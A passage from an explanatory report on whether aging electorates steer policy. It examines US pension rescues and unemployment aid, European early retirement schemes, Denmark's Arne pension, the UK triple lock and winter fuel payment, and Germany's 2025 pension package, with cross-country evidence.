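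Other multi-employer plans had the same problem but no senator as well placed to help them. In July 2019 the House voted by 264 to 169 to lend them money, with 29 Republicans in favour, but the Senate never took up the bill. After Democrats won control of the Senate, they put a more generous version into the March 2021 relief law, which they passed through budget reconciliation without a Republican vote in either chamber. Republicans on the House labour committee called the pension rescue an "ill-conceived taxpayer-funded bailout".

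The plans do not have to repay the money. PBGC gives each eligible plan a lump sum from general Treasury funds that should be enough to pay full benefits until 2051, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. By May 2026 it had approved about $77.9 billion for 161 plans with 1.8 million participants, or roughly $43,000 per participant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026). That is less than the $90.4 billion the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in 2022, and PBGC's *BOD Meeting Minutes* (2026) also record a lower cost than expected.

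The participants include people still at work, but the benefits favour older members. A member who was 65 in 2021 could draw a full pension for up to thirty years before the money is due to run out in 2051, the year a member who was 35 in 2021 will turn 65. Younger members gain mainly because an insurer that expected to run out of money in 2026 should now last for about forty years.

The rescue went beyond what the government had promised, which was only to insure pensions up to a limit, using premiums. It pays the full pensions that employers and unions had promised. For a 30-year worker due $2,020 a month, the insurance would have covered a little over half.

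The bankruptcy of Delphi, a car-parts maker, is a better test of whether older people get help because of their age. When the PBGC took over Delphi's pension plans in 2009, General Motors, its former parent, made up the losses of unionised retirees. It did not do this for about 20,000 salaried retirees, some of whom lost more than half of their pensions. A bill to restore their benefits passed the House in July 2022 by 254 to 175 and then died in the Senate. The two groups were of similar ages and had worked for the same company, but the salaried retirees had neither a union contract nor a union that General Motors needed to keep on its side.

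### Retired public employees and the over-65 deduction

The Social Security Fairness Act, which Biden signed on 5 January 2025, repealed two rules that reduced benefits for people with pensions from government jobs not covered by Social Security, including many teachers, police officers and firefighters, and for their spouses. The repeal was unrelated to job loss.

Social Security replaces a larger share of low earnings than of high ones. In 2024 it paid 90 per cent of the first $1,174 of a worker's average monthly earnings, and smaller shares above that. The ordinary formula gives $900 a month to a worker who averaged $1,000 a month over a lifetime. It gives the same amount to a teacher who averaged $1,000 from occasional jobs covered by Social Security but also has a state pension of $3,000 a month, because it treats the teacher as a low earner. One of the repealed rules could reduce the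 90 per cent to 40, leaving the teacher with $400. Under the new law, the teacher gets $900.

The old rules were crude, and many retirees did not learn of them until their first payment came. Still, the case for abolishing them was weak, since the extra money goes to people whose earnings only look low. The CBO put the cost of repeal at about $196 billion over ten years and expected the Social Security trust funds to run out about six months sooner as a result. Congress did not raise taxes or cut other spending to pay for it.

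Supporters in the House had to use a discharge petition, which lets 218 members force a vote that the leadership has not scheduled. The bill then passed the House 327 to 75 and the Senate 76 to 20. All the recipients are older people or soon will be, but tens of millions of other retirees depend on the same trust funds and gained nothing. If politicians were simply trying to please older voters, they would have had reason to protect the funds. Teachers' unions, which usually back Democrats, and police organisations, which often back Republicans, had campaigned for repeal for years. Their members each had a lot to gain, while the cost to any other retiree was small and some years away.

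The over-65 deduction is the only measure here that Congress tied to age alone. From 2025 to 2028, it lets each taxpayer aged 65 or over subtract up to $6,000 from taxable income. For a single person, the deduction shrinks by 6 cents for every dollar of income above $75,000 and disappears at $175,000. Someone in the 12 per cent tax bracket saves up to $720 a year. Retirees who were already too poor to owe income tax save nothing.

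In 2024 Trump promised to end taxes on Social Security benefits. Republicans needed reconciliation to pass the July 2025 tax law, since no Democrat voted for it and the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate. Senate rules do not allow a reconciliation bill to change Social Security, so Republicans offered older taxpayers a deduction instead. The deduction does not fully keep the promise, because people aged 62 to 64 who draw Social Security don't qualify.

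The deduction for people over 65 is the best evidence in this group for the influence of older voters, who leaned towards Trump in 2024. But the same law also gave deductions to people who earn tips or overtime, two other groups Trump had courted, and created savings accounts for newborn children. The overtime deduction was projected to cost about as much as the one for older people, and mostly helps people of working age. Republicans were funding several campaign promises, and the deduction for older people was one of them. All three deductions expire after 2028.

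### Pandemic unemployment benefits

The expanded unemployment benefits of 2020 and 2021 cost more than all the other measures in the table combined. Congress passed them in March 2020 as part of the first large relief law, which the Senate approved 96 to 0 and the House approved without a recorded vote.

The CARES Act of 2020 added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July. The average benefit was about $370 a week and the average wage about $970, so the two payments together would replace the average worker's full pay. Congress chose a flat amount because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. Someone who had earned $500 a week and normally got $250 in benefits now received $850. Four Republican senators tried to limit benefits to a worker's previous wage, but their amendment failed on a 48–48 vote.

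A second programme covered people whom unemployment insurance normally excludes, such as the self-employed and gig workers. It also covered people who had been about to start a job that the pandemic cancelled, including some with no work history, which is rare in American policy. A graduate who had never worked could collect only if a job offer had fallen through. Young workers were among the hardest hit, with unemployment among under-25s above 27 per cent in April 2020, and they received the same $600 as everyone else.

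Congress could act quickly because the losses were sudden, public and spread across every district, and governments had ordered many of the closures. Nobody had to show who was to blame for each lost job. Older workers also benefited, but there is no sign that their votes determined Congress's decision.

The supplement lapsed in the summer of 2020 when the parties could not agree on an extension. Trump used disaster-relief money to pay a smaller one for a few weeks. In December Congress restored it at $300 a week and extended the other programmes, according to CBO's cost estimate for the law. The March 2021 relief law continued them until 6 September. About half the states, nearly all with Republican governors, withdrew from some or all of the programmes early, arguing that the payments discouraged people from taking jobs. When the programmes ended, more than seven million people lost their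 benefits.

The March 2021 law gave unemployed workers six more months of benefits and the pension plans enough money for thirty years, with the same votes and by the same procedure. Jobs were returning quickly, while the pension deficits were not going to disappear. But the pension plans also had unions and trustees who had been lobbying for a rescue for years. The unemployed had no comparable organisation, and most of them soon went back to work. Democrats could have used the law to cover gig workers permanently, but did not.

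## Early retirement for displaced industrial workers in Europe

From the 1960s, and on a much larger scale in the 1970s and 1980s, several European governments made it a deliberate policy to pay older industrial workers to leave the labour force. In the United States, some people who lost factory jobs ended up on disability insurance instead.

### The schemes

Conde-Ruiz and Galasso (2003), in *Early retirement*, collected the rules of the first schemes in fifteen rich countries. Most of the European ones dated from 1961 to 1977 and covered older people who were unemployed or redundant. These were the main ones in Germany and France:

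| Country | Began | Lowest age | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1973 | 60 | Unemployed for at least 52 weeks |
| Germany | 1973 | 60 | 35 years of contributions and unable to work, taking the job market into account |
| Germany | 1979–82 | 58–59 | Redundant in certain industries, such as steel, cars and chemicals |
| Germany | 1984 | 58 | Employer fills the vacancy from outside the firm |
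| France | 1962, 1972 | 60 | Redundant for economic reasons |
| France | 1977–80 | 55 | Redundant for economic reasons |
| France | 1982 | 55 | Employer hires a young or unemployed person for two years |
| France | 1984 | 50–55 | Steelworkers in firms that were restructuring |

In Germany, a man who lost his job on his 59th birthday could draw unemployment benefit for a year and then a pension at 60. Conde-Ruiz and Galasso cite an estimate that 37 per cent of German men aged 59 were on disability or unemployment benefits, compared with 21 per cent in France and about 12 per cent in the US.

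Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) report in *Introduction and Summary*, the overview of a twelve-country research project, that after the German reform of 1972 each extra year of work raised a worker's pension by only about 2.2 per cent. Someone entitled to 1,000 marks a month who worked another year gave up 12,000 marks of pension and got 22 marks a month more afterwards. It would take about 45 years to recover the 12,000 marks at that rate.

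Denmark went further in 1979 with *efterløn* ("post-employment wage"), a voluntary scheme that members of unemployment insurance funds could use from age 60 even if they had not lost their jobs. Within five years the employment rate of men aged 61 to 65 had fallen by 35 per cent.

Employment among older men fell across most of Europe. The share of Frenchmen aged 55 to 64 who were working or looking for work dropped from 80 per cent in the 1960s to 41 per cent in 2000, and in Germany from 83 to 55 per cent. In the United States it fell from 85 to 67 per cent.

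### The bargain and who paid for it

Early retirement suited everyone who negotiated it. Pay in large industrial firms usually rose with years of service, so the oldest workers were often the most expensive. They were also the hardest to dismiss, because German law makes firms consider age and length of service when choosing whom to make redundant. A firm cutting jobs might have had to start with its youngest and cheapest workers. Early retirement let it part with the oldest instead, and many firms topped up the benefits to persuade them to leave.

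Unions could accept job cuts on these terms because senior members left with an income and younger ones kept their jobs. Governments kept the unemployment figures down, because people on an early pension do not count as looking for work. The British Labour Party was open about this in its 1987 manifesto, estimating that extending a similar scheme to men over 60 would cut unemployment by up to 160,000.

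Most of the cost fell on people who took no part in the negotiations. In a pay-as-you-go pension system, today's workers pay for today's retirees. In an invented example, a country has 100 workers and 30 pensioners, and the pension is half the average wage, so workers must contribute 15 per cent of wages. If five workers retire early, 95 workers have to support 35 pensioners, and the contribution rises to 18.4 per cent. The rate goes up by more than a fifth when only one worker in twenty leaves, because each early retiree stops paying in and starts drawing a pension. A firm that shed older workers paid a little of this increase through its own contributions and saved all of their wages.

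The schemes mostly served people with less schooling. In 1995, 51 per cent of Frenchmen aged 55 to 64 with no further education had retired, compared with 29 per cent of those with higher education. The Danish figures were 33 and 15 per cent. Poorer health among manual workers probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Why early retirement can win a majority

Conde-Ruiz and Galasso asked why most voters would agree to pay for early retirement. In their model, voters are low-paid workers, high-paid workers or retirees. A proportional tax on wages finances the same pension for every retiree. Voters decide by majority on the tax rate and, separately, on whether people who stop work early also get the full pension.

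Free time is worth the same to everyone in the model, but it costs low-paid people less in lost wages. Suppose a year off is worth 15,000 euros, low-paid workers earn 20,000 a year and high-paid workers earn 40,000. Without a tax, both prefer to work. Once the tax passes 25 per cent, low-paid workers take home less than 15,000, so they retire early if their pension is the same whether or not they do. High-paid workers keep working until the tax passes 62.5 per cent.

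Low-paid workers favour early retirement if they value free time enough to accept smaller pensions. High-paid workers oppose it because they would get a smaller pension and no extra free time. Retirees with full careers also oppose it because they would have to share the pension money with more people. Retirees with incomplete careers favour it because they would otherwise get nothing.

Suppose 100 retirees and 100 workers vote on the scheme, and 60 of the workers are low-paid. In normal times only the low-paid workers support it, so it gets 60 of the 200 votes and fails. If factory closures leave 45 of the retirees without a full career, they support it too, and it passes with 105 votes. A generation later the closures are long over, but the 60 low-paid workers who used the scheme have become retirees with incomplete careers. Another 60 low-paid workers expect to use it, so it keeps its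 majority, now with 120 votes, even though the shock was temporary.

In this model, retirees split according to their work records and workers according to their pay, rather than by age. An ageing electorate would not necessarily help an early retirement scheme, and an electorate with many retirees on full pensions might vote it down.

The early schemes mostly required unemployment or redundancy, which fits this account. These conditions would fit just as well if firms and unions had designed the schemes while most voters paid little attention, and the model includes neither firms nor unions. The model also requires low-paid workers to be at least half the workforce. Even then, it allows a second stable outcome with pensions but no early retirement, so it is better at explaining why a scheme lasts than why a particular country adopts one.

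A one-off payment to redundant workers would have avoided the lasting cost of early retirement. In *The Macroeconomic of Early Retirement*, Conde-Ruiz and Galasso argue that this payment would have cost workers at the time more, and that high earners blocked it because they wanted lower taxes immediately. In the published version, Conde-Ruiz and Galasso (2004) also give a role to low earners who hoped to retire early themselves.

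### Whether early exits freed jobs for the young

Politicians often defended early retirement as a way to help young people. In Lille in 1981 Pierre Mauroy, the French prime minister, asked workers of 55 and over to retire and "release jobs so that everyone can have a job". Svend Auken, the Danish labour minister, told parliament in 1978 that youth unemployment could mean "losing a whole generation of young persons".

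Gruber and colleagues found no sign that it worked. They compared the employment of older people with that of people aged 20 to 24 before and after several reforms:

| Reform | Employment of older people | Youth employment | Youth unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1972–76 | −7 points (ages 55–64) | −2 points | +1.7 points |
| France, 1971–93 | −21 points (ages 55–64) | about −21 points | rose |
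| Denmark, 1978–83 | −23 points (men 61–65) | −4 points | +4 points |

These years include the recessions that followed the oil shocks, when workers of every age lost jobs. The researchers adjusted for national income, growth and the size of manufacturing, and the pattern stayed much the same. They also argue that youth unemployment did not prompt the reforms in the table, or at least not the earliest French ones, so the results do not simply reflect an existing youth jobs crisis. This argument is hard to reconcile with Auken's speech, which they quote.

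The later period, when older people went back to work, is probably better evidence. Across the twelve countries, their employment rose by 8.1 points on average, while youth employment rose by 4.7 points and youth unemployment fell by 2.6. In estimates that pool all countries and years and control for economic conditions, each extra point of employment among older people is associated with an extra 0.5 to 0.9 points among the young. Only one of the eight estimates for youth unemployment associates more work among older people with higher youth unemployment, and it is on the border of statistical significance.

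This is strong evidence against the idea that each early retiree makes room for a young worker, but weaker evidence that keeping older people in work creates jobs for the young, since a good economy raises employment in both groups. National figures also cannot show what happened inside the French and German firms that had to hire a replacement. Some young people surely got those jobs, but too few to show up in the totals.

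### Winding the schemes back

Governments took much longer to close these routes than to open them. Germany passed a law in 1992 to reduce pensions taken early, but began phasing in the reductions only in 1998, 25 years after the first early pensions. The employment rate among people aged 55 to 64 then rose from about 40 per cent in 1997 to 49 per cent in 2006, and youth employment did not fall.

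France lowered the normal pension age from 65 to 60 in 1983. In 1993 it raised the number of working years needed for a full pension from 37.5 to 40 and made the pension formula less generous. Employment among men aged 60 to 64 kept falling until 1998. The government tried to apply the 40-year rule to public employees in 1995, but dropped the plan after strikes stopped the railways for weeks.

Britain's Job Release Scheme, which began in 1977, was separate from the pension system. The government ended it in 1988, and by 1993 employment among men in their early sixties had started to rise. Ending a pension right that people have planned around is harder and usually takes years of notice.

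### Denmark's cuts and its new early pension

Cutting early retirement was politically risky in Denmark. Before the 1998 election, the Social Democrats promised not to touch *efterløn*, the country's voluntary early retirement scheme. They agreed to cut it later that year and lost power in 2001. Many Danes still blame the defeat partly on the broken promise.

In 2006 Denmark's centre-right government and the Social Democrats, among others, agreed to raise the ages for *efterløn* and the state pension. Regeringen's *Aftale om fremtidens velstand og velfærd og investeringer i fremtiden* (2006) gives as reasons that people could expect to live about two years longer than in 1995 and that the large post-war generation was about to retire. The increases were to begin more than a decade later, but a further agreement in 2011, *Aftale om senere tilbagetrækning* ("Agreement on later retirement"),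 brought them forward by five years. It also shortened *efterløn* from five years to three, and a bill that went to the Folketinget, the parliament, in October 2025 keeps it at three years before the state pension age.

The rise in Denmark's pension age, which is now 67 and will reach 70 in 2040, created a new grievance. The Social Democrats' policy paper *En mere retfærdig pension* describes the higher age as unfair to people who started work at 16. The party used a brewery worker named Arne to make the point in its 2019 campaign, and Danes still call the resulting early pension the "Arne pension".

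A Social Democratic government agreed on the new pension in October 2020 with two parties to its left and the nationalist Danish People's Party. Under Regeringen's *Aftale om en ny ret til tidlig pension* (2020), people with 42, 43 or 44 years in the labour market by the age of 61 could retire one, two or three years before the state pension age, respectively. Someone who has worked continuously since 17 has 44 years by then, while someone who started after finishing a degree at 25 has 36 and does not qualify. Time on unemployment benefit, sick pay and parental leave counts towards the total, and no doctor or caseworker has to approve the claim.

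The new pension therefore compensates people for a long working life, whether or not they lost a job. A worker displaced at 50 gets no help from it until well into his sixties. But it fits common ideas of who deserves help, since applicants must have worked and paid in for decades.

Denmark's *tidlig pension* (early pension) had 12,500 recipients in 2024, far fewer than the 32,300 the government had forecast, according to Finansministeriet og Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Opdateret model og fremskrivning for tidlig pension* (2025), an analysis by the finance and employment ministries. Only about one in five eligible people claimed it, a much lower share than officials had expected from their experience with *efterløn*, an older early retirement scheme. The ministries put its average cost for 2026 to 2035 at about 1.2 billion kroner (160 million euros) a year. They also estimated that it would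 reduce employment by only 2,000 people, because many recipients would have stopped working anyway.

The ministries expected numbers to keep falling, to 4,200 in 2040, because younger generations stay in education longer and fewer of them will qualify. By Conde-Ruiz and Galasso's reasoning, support should weaken as the group of potential users shrinks. The government has nevertheless made the pension more generous. In November 2024 FH, the main trade union confederation, proposed an extra year and 3,058 kroner more a month in *Styrk retten til tidlig pension*. The Social Democrats campaigned on a similar plan in the March 2026 election, and in November 2026 they agreed with two left-wing parties on a budget that raises the benefit by 3,162 kroner a month.

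Denmark plans to raise its early retirement benefit, the Arne pension, to 19,148 kroner a month before tax, according to the B.T. newspaper report *Flere søger ret til Arne-pension efter løfte om højere ydelse* (2026). People born from 1963 to 1965 would be able to retire up to four years early, and 41 years of work would be enough to retire one year early. Parliament plans its final vote for 18 December 2026. About 9,200 people were on the pension in October, and monthly applications have risen by some 60 per cent since the government announced the increase. An application only secures the right to retire early, so it is too soon to say how many applicants will do so.

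Dansk Industri, the employers' federation, objects that the expansion will shrink the workforce most in rural areas, according to B.T.'s *Arne-pension svækker arbejdsstyrken mest i landkommuner* (2026). Pension contributors will not pay for the expansion this time. The budget raises money by capping tax relief on interest payments and adding an extra tax on large inheritances, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Finanslov giver flere penge til folkepensionister og folk på Arnepension* (2026). It also gives more to the poorest pensioners and benefits young people by making public transport free for those aged 17 to 21.

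*Efterløn*, the ordinary disability pension and a "senior pension" for people close to retirement who can no longer work much also still exist, according to Faglig Senior's *Førtidige tilbagetrækningsordninger er vigtige* (2025). A centre-right government introduced the senior pension in 2019. In October 2026 the Social Democrats tried to tighten it by testing whether applicants could do any job, not just their most recent one, which would have saved 800 million kroner in 2030. They dropped the plan because the other parties to the 2019 agreement refused to support it, according to B.T.'s *Regeringen dropper planerne* (2026). By convention, Danish parties do not change such agreements without the others' consent, which makes a scheme hard for a government to cut.

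### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The European Union's own programme for displaced workers is closer to TAA than to early retirement. The EU created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 for people who had lost their jobs to changes in world trade. In 2009 it extended the fund to workers who lost their jobs in the financial crisis, and since 2021 the fund has covered large restructurings whatever the cause. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) mentions automation, so layoffs caused by AI would qualify.

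The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps to pay for training, careers advice and job search, normally when at least 200 people lose their jobs. National governments must apply on workers' behalf, and some have rarely or never done so. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from 186 million euros to 30 million, in 2018 prices. Denmark's early pension alone costs more than four times as much as the fund can spend.

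In April 2026 the European Parliament voted 566 to 67 to let the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund help workers before they lose their jobs (European Parliament, *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*, 2026). An employer that has announced mass redundancies can now ask its government to apply, if the company pays the national share of the cost. The money can be spent on retraining and advice but not on allowances, start-up grants or short-time pay.

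Each company can receive up to 4 million euros a year in each country. That is 20,000 euros per person if 200 jobs are at risk, but only 2,000 euros per person if 2,000 jobs are. Until 30 June each year, at least 40 per cent of the fund is reserved for people who have already lost their jobs, so about five companies claiming the maximum could use up the rest. The fund's rules expire at the end of 2027, and the EU will have to renew them for the fund to continue.

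## Pension politics in Britain and Germany, and the cross-country evidence

State pensions are the most direct test of whether older voters get what they want. They are the largest benefit in both Britain and Germany, nearly everyone who draws one is over 60, and people of working age pay most of the cost. In Germany's February 2025 election, about 42 per cent of eligible voters were 60 or over and about 13 per cent were under 30. In Britain, people aged 65 and over were almost twice as likely to vote in 2024 as those under 25, according to an Ipsos estimate cited in Klemperer's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*.

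### The British triple lock

In 2011 Britain's Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition introduced the triple lock, which raises the state pension each April by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. Between 1980 and 2010 the pension had risen only with prices and had fallen well behind earnings.

The rule raises pensions faster than wages when the economy is unsteady. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prices rise by 10 per cent in one year and earnings by 5. In the second year earnings rise by 7 per cent and prices by 2, so earnings catch up with prices. In the third year earnings rise by 4 per cent and prices by 2.

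| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 100 | 110.0 | 112.2 | 114.4 |
| Average earnings | 100 | 105.0 | 112.4 | 116.8 |
| Pension under the triple lock | 100 | 110.0 | 117.7 | 122.4 |
| Pension under the rule planned from 2030 | 100 | 110.0 | 112.8 | 116.8 |

Under the triple lock, the pension rises by the full increase in prices in the first year and by the full recovery in wages in the second. It ends up about 5 per cent higher relative to earnings, and the gain is permanent. For a pensioner who started with 12,500 pounds a year, that is worth about 700 pounds in the third year.

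In *What a ratchet!*, an analysis for the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice and Clegg (2026) count eight years since the triple lock began in which prices or the 2.5 per cent minimum outpaced earnings, or something else unusual happened. The government suspended the earnings part in April 2022 because workers returning from furlough had made wage growth look far higher than it was.

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) puts the state pension bill at 154 billion pounds in 2026–27. IFS (2026) estimates that this is 16 billion more than if pensions had risen with earnings since 2010, and that a full new pension is about 1,500 pounds a year higher as a result. Curtice and Clegg put the extra spending at 12.6 billion, counting from 2012, or about 9 billion after allowing for the income tax pensioners pay and the means-tested benefits they no longer need. Keeping the triple lock until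 2050 would cost about 20 billion pounds a year in today's terms by IFS's central estimate, but the figure could be anywhere from 5 billion to 40 billion.

The triple lock has done little for the poorest pensioners. Curtice and Clegg find that pensioner poverty fell by 15.8 percentage points between 1997–98 and 2011–12, mainly because of a means-tested top-up now called Pension Credit, and has risen by 2.3 points since. The typical pensioner household has caught up with the typical working-age one. The state pension has grown at twice the rate of working-age unemployment benefits. The same governments set both rates, so this comparison is probably the best British evidence that policy favours the old.

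Young people do not seem to resent the triple lock much. In a 2026 survey, YouGov found that 66 per cent of Britons wanted to keep it and 14 per cent did not. Those aged 18 to 34 also supported it, by 44 per cent to 21. But 55 per cent of over-65s opposed a triple lock on benefits for children. *Together against poverty in later life*, a 2025 study by the charity Independent Age, reports that all but one of the popular policies it tested for helping poor pensioners had net support in every age group.

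### The winter fuel payment

The winter fuel payment is worth 200 pounds a year to a pensioner household, or 300 if someone in it is 80 or over. Until 2024 it went to pensioners whatever their income. On 29 July 2024, less than a month after Labour took office, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, limited it in England and Wales to people on Pension Credit and some other means-tested benefits. The Treasury expected to save 1.4 billion pounds that year and 1.5 billion the next, according to *Winter Fuel Payment (WFP)* (2024), a briefing by Age UK, a charity for older people that opposed the cut.

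The number of Winter Fuel Payments fell from 10.6 million to 1.3 million in one winter, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Winter Fuel Payment statistics for winter 2024 to 2025*. The government estimated that the cut would push 50,000 more pensioners into relative poverty that year, a figure Age UK quotes in a second briefing.

A Conservative motion in the House of Commons' *Winter Fuel Payment* (2024) complained that ministers had used an urgency exemption to make the winter fuel payment rules before consulting the official advisory committee, and had published no impact assessment. A minister later told peers, in the House of Lords' *Winter Fuel Payment*, that the government had needed immediate savings because of a £22 billion gap in the public finances.

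Labour did badly in the local elections of May 2025, and many of its MPs blamed the cut to Winter Fuel Payments. On 9 June, after a single winter, the government restored the payment to every pensioner in England and Wales with a taxable income of 35,000 pounds or less. That covered about 9 million people, more than three-quarters of pensioners, according to the government press release *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter*. The change cost about 1.25 billion pounds, nearly three-quarters of the original saving, and left a saving of 450 million pounds compared with paying everyone.

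The other 2 million or so pensioners receive the money too, unless they opt out, and the tax authority takes it back. The threshold applies to each person separately, so a couple on 34,000 pounds each keep the payment, while a single pensioner on 36,000 loses all of it. Keir Starmer's government designed this arrangement and Andy Burnham's has kept it. The minister Baroness Sherlock defended it in November 2026 as simple, fair and cheap to run (UK Parliament, *Winter Fuel Payment*, 2026).

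The age of those affected surely helped bring about the reversal. But in 2025 Labour MPs also rebelled against cuts to disability benefits and partly blocked them (de Vries and Baumberg Geiger 2026), and many of the people who would have lost money were of working age. In both cases the government had to find savings quickly and tried to take money from people who were already receiving it or expected to, which may have mattered as much as their age.

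### The change planned for 2030

On 29 September 2026 Burnham announced that the triple lock would change from April 2030. The pension would still rise each year by inflation or 2.5 per cent, whichever is higher. It would rise by more only if needed to keep it from falling below its 2029–30 level relative to earnings, a record high. In the third year of the example above, the pension is still slightly ahead of earnings, so it rises by 3.6 per cent while earnings rise by 4 per cent.

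*Prime Minister Andy Burnham sets out plans* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) puts the saving at £15 billion a year by the end of the 2030s and £50 billion by 2050. The minister Bell explains in *The Future of the Triple Lock* (2026) that these figures are not adjusted for inflation. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, £50 billion in 2050 is worth about £31 billion today, which is above the IFS's central estimate of the triple lock's cost but within its range.

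The government intends to spend the savings on a National Care Service that would give older people in England free personal care, such as help with washing and eating. Most of the money would therefore still go to older people. Someone who is 80 now will lose little, because the savings build up slowly. People who are still working will lose the most, because they will retire on smaller pensions than the triple lock would have given them, although they will also pay somewhat less tax.

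Serra (2026) reports in *Plans to tamper with the pension triple lock* that Sharon Graham, leader of the Unite union, warned of "electoral suicide" and that Nigel Farage, leader of Reform UK, spoke of an offensive against the elderly. Herbert (2026) points out in *Reform attack Burnham's plans to scrap triple lock* that Reform's politicians had themselves argued for scrapping the triple lock. Age UK had asked in April for it to continue into the next Parliament.

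The public was less hostile than the politicians. When YouGov asked only about changing the triple lock, 26 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. After the speech, YouGov's *Britons support changing triple lock to fund care service* reported 48 per cent in favour and 28 per cent against, with support from 66 per cent of Labour voters but only 27 per cent of Reform voters. Survation's *Where will the public land on Andy Burnham’s Triple Lock changes* (2026) found a larger lead, 64 per cent to 15, and majority support among those aged 55 and over. Survation first showed respondents two clips of Burnham explaining the plan, so its figures are closer to the government's best case than to what voters will think after a campaign against the plan.

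Burnham's government has promised to legislate before the next election, which must take place by August 2029. As of 22 October 2026 it had not introduced a bill, according to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?* (2026). Voters will be able to elect a party that would cancel the change before it costs any of them money.

### Germany's pension package

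In Germany the dispute was over the pension level, which is the pension of someone who earned the average wage for 45 years as a percentage of today's average wage, both measured after social contributions but before tax. The level fell from about 53 per cent in 2000 to about 48 per cent, where an earlier law held it until 2025. Without a new law it would have begun to fall again as the large post-war generation retired.

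The coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to hold the pension level at 48 per cent until 2031. The bill also gave parents, mostly mothers, more pension credit for children born before 1992. A companion measure let people who work past the normal pension age earn up to 2,000 euros a month free of income tax. The SPD had campaigned for the guaranteed level, the CSU for the mothers' pension and the CDU for the tax break.

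The Young Group, 18 CDU and CSU members who had entered the Bundestag young, objected to the bill's effect on pensions after 2031. The coalition agreement had promised the 48 per cent level only until then, but under the bill later pensions would start from that higher base. This would keep the pension level about one percentage point above where it would otherwise have been, making every pension about 2 per cent larger. The group put the cost at well over 100 billion euros by 2040, most of which their own generation would pay.

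The rebels in the coalition had enough votes to block the pension bill, because the coalition held 328 of the 630 seats, only 12 more than an absolute majority. But the SPD refused to change the text, and a defeat could have brought down Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government in its first year. The Left Party, which wanted higher pensions, then announced it would abstain, lowering the number of votes the coalition needed. On 5 December 2025 the bill passed with slightly more than an absolute majority anyway, because most of the rebels voted for it.

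The coalition appointed a commission to propose how to finance pensions after 2031 and asked it to report by the middle of 2026. The coalition gave the rebels a seat, which went to Pascal Reddig, the Young Group's chairman. The guarantee and the credits for mothers, which benefit older Germans, had already become law.

Conflict between old and young voters only partly explains this outcome. The SPD and the unions regard the pension level as a promise to workers, and some of the beneficiaries were still in their fifties. Most people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland doubt that their state pension is safe, yet oppose reforms such as a higher pension age, according to a YouGov survey reported in GB News' *State pension 'unaffordable' for future retirees*. A politician who wanted to cut pensions to help the young could not count on their support.

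### The argument that old electorates favour the old

Tim Vlandas, a political economist at Oxford, argues more broadly in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* that retired voters have different economic interests from everyone else. They live on pensions and savings, so inflation hurts them more than unemployment does, and they have less time to benefit from spending on schools or childcare. Since they vote more than the young, governments spend on pensions, keep inflation low and neglect investment. Growth suffers, but retired voters do not punish the government because their incomes do not depend on growth. He calls the result "gerontonomia", an economy run for the old.

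Under Britain's Conservative governments, pensions and house prices did well while the economy did badly. In 2019, nearly 70 per cent of voters over 70 chose the Conservatives, while 56 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 chose Labour. The Conservatives lost heavily in 2024, after years of weak growth and a burst of high inflation, which suggests that older voters would not tolerate a weak economy indefinitely.

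Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, makes a related case about the United States in his 2026 book *Gerontocracy in America*. In an excerpt, *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’*, he puts the median age of actual voters at about 52, rising to 55 or 56 outside presidential elections and 65 in primaries. The first two figures are close to those in the earlier median voter example. Moyn argues that older Americans also have private power because they own most of the wealth, hold on to good jobs and houses, and give most of the campaign money.

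He proposes age limits for politicians and more voting power for the young. He would also spend more on the old, including a promise of long-term care, in the hope that greater security will make them more willing to give up their positions. Europe's early retirement schemes are a reason to doubt that this would help the young, since they got older workers out of their jobs without any visible gain for younger people.

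Current Affairs' *Old People Aren't The Problem* replies that Moyn has mistaken a divide of wealth for one of age. The richest tenth of older people hold most of that age group's wealth, and more than six million older Americans are poor. The review also disputes his claim that AARP, the large membership organisation for older Americans, is the best-funded lobby in history, because AARP spends much of its budget on services and less on lobbying than the Chamber of Commerce or the drug industry. Klemperer accepts that unequal turnout distorts policy, but his remedy is compulsory voting, as in Australia, so that everyone keeps one vote.

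The best reply to Vlandas concerns what older people want. Alexander-Shaw, in *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, reports that four in ten British pensioners think education spending should be higher, while only three in ten think so about pensions. Many of them have grandchildren. She also doubts that ageing produced the low-inflation policies of recent decades, which suited many businesses and followed changes in the world economy. But she accepts that older voters can act together on a single issue. A Conservative plan to make people pay for care out of the value of their homes was one reason Theresa May lost her majority in 2017.

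### What the cross-country studies found

The amount each older person receives is a better measure of older people's influence than total pension spending, which rises with the number of pensioners even when politicians do nothing. If a country goes from 20 pensioners per 100 adults to 25 and each pension stays the same, total spending rises by a quarter.

In *Are Aging OECD Welfare States on the Path to Gerontocracy?*, Markus Tepe and Pieter Vanhuysse (2009) distinguished total pension spending from the generosity of individual pensions in 18 democracies between 1980 and 2002. Ageing went with higher total spending, as expected when there are more pensioners. But it did not make individual pensions more generous, and if anything they became less so. Tepe and Vanhuysse concluded that the rich democracies were not yet gerontocracies. Their data end before much of the post-war generation retired,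 so the study is better evidence of what ageing had done by 2002 than of what it could do later.

Assaf Razin, Efraim Sadka and Phillip Swagel (2002) had earlier found something similar in the United States and Western Europe. Where more people depended on each worker, taxes on labour were lower and benefits less generous, after allowing for other influences. Their explanation is that the median voter is still working. As the number of dependants grows, each worker has to pay more to keep benefits the same, so a voter of 50 may prefer smaller benefits. The economist Richard Disney disputed the finding in 2007, arguing that it depended on how the three had measured dependency and the size of the welfare state.

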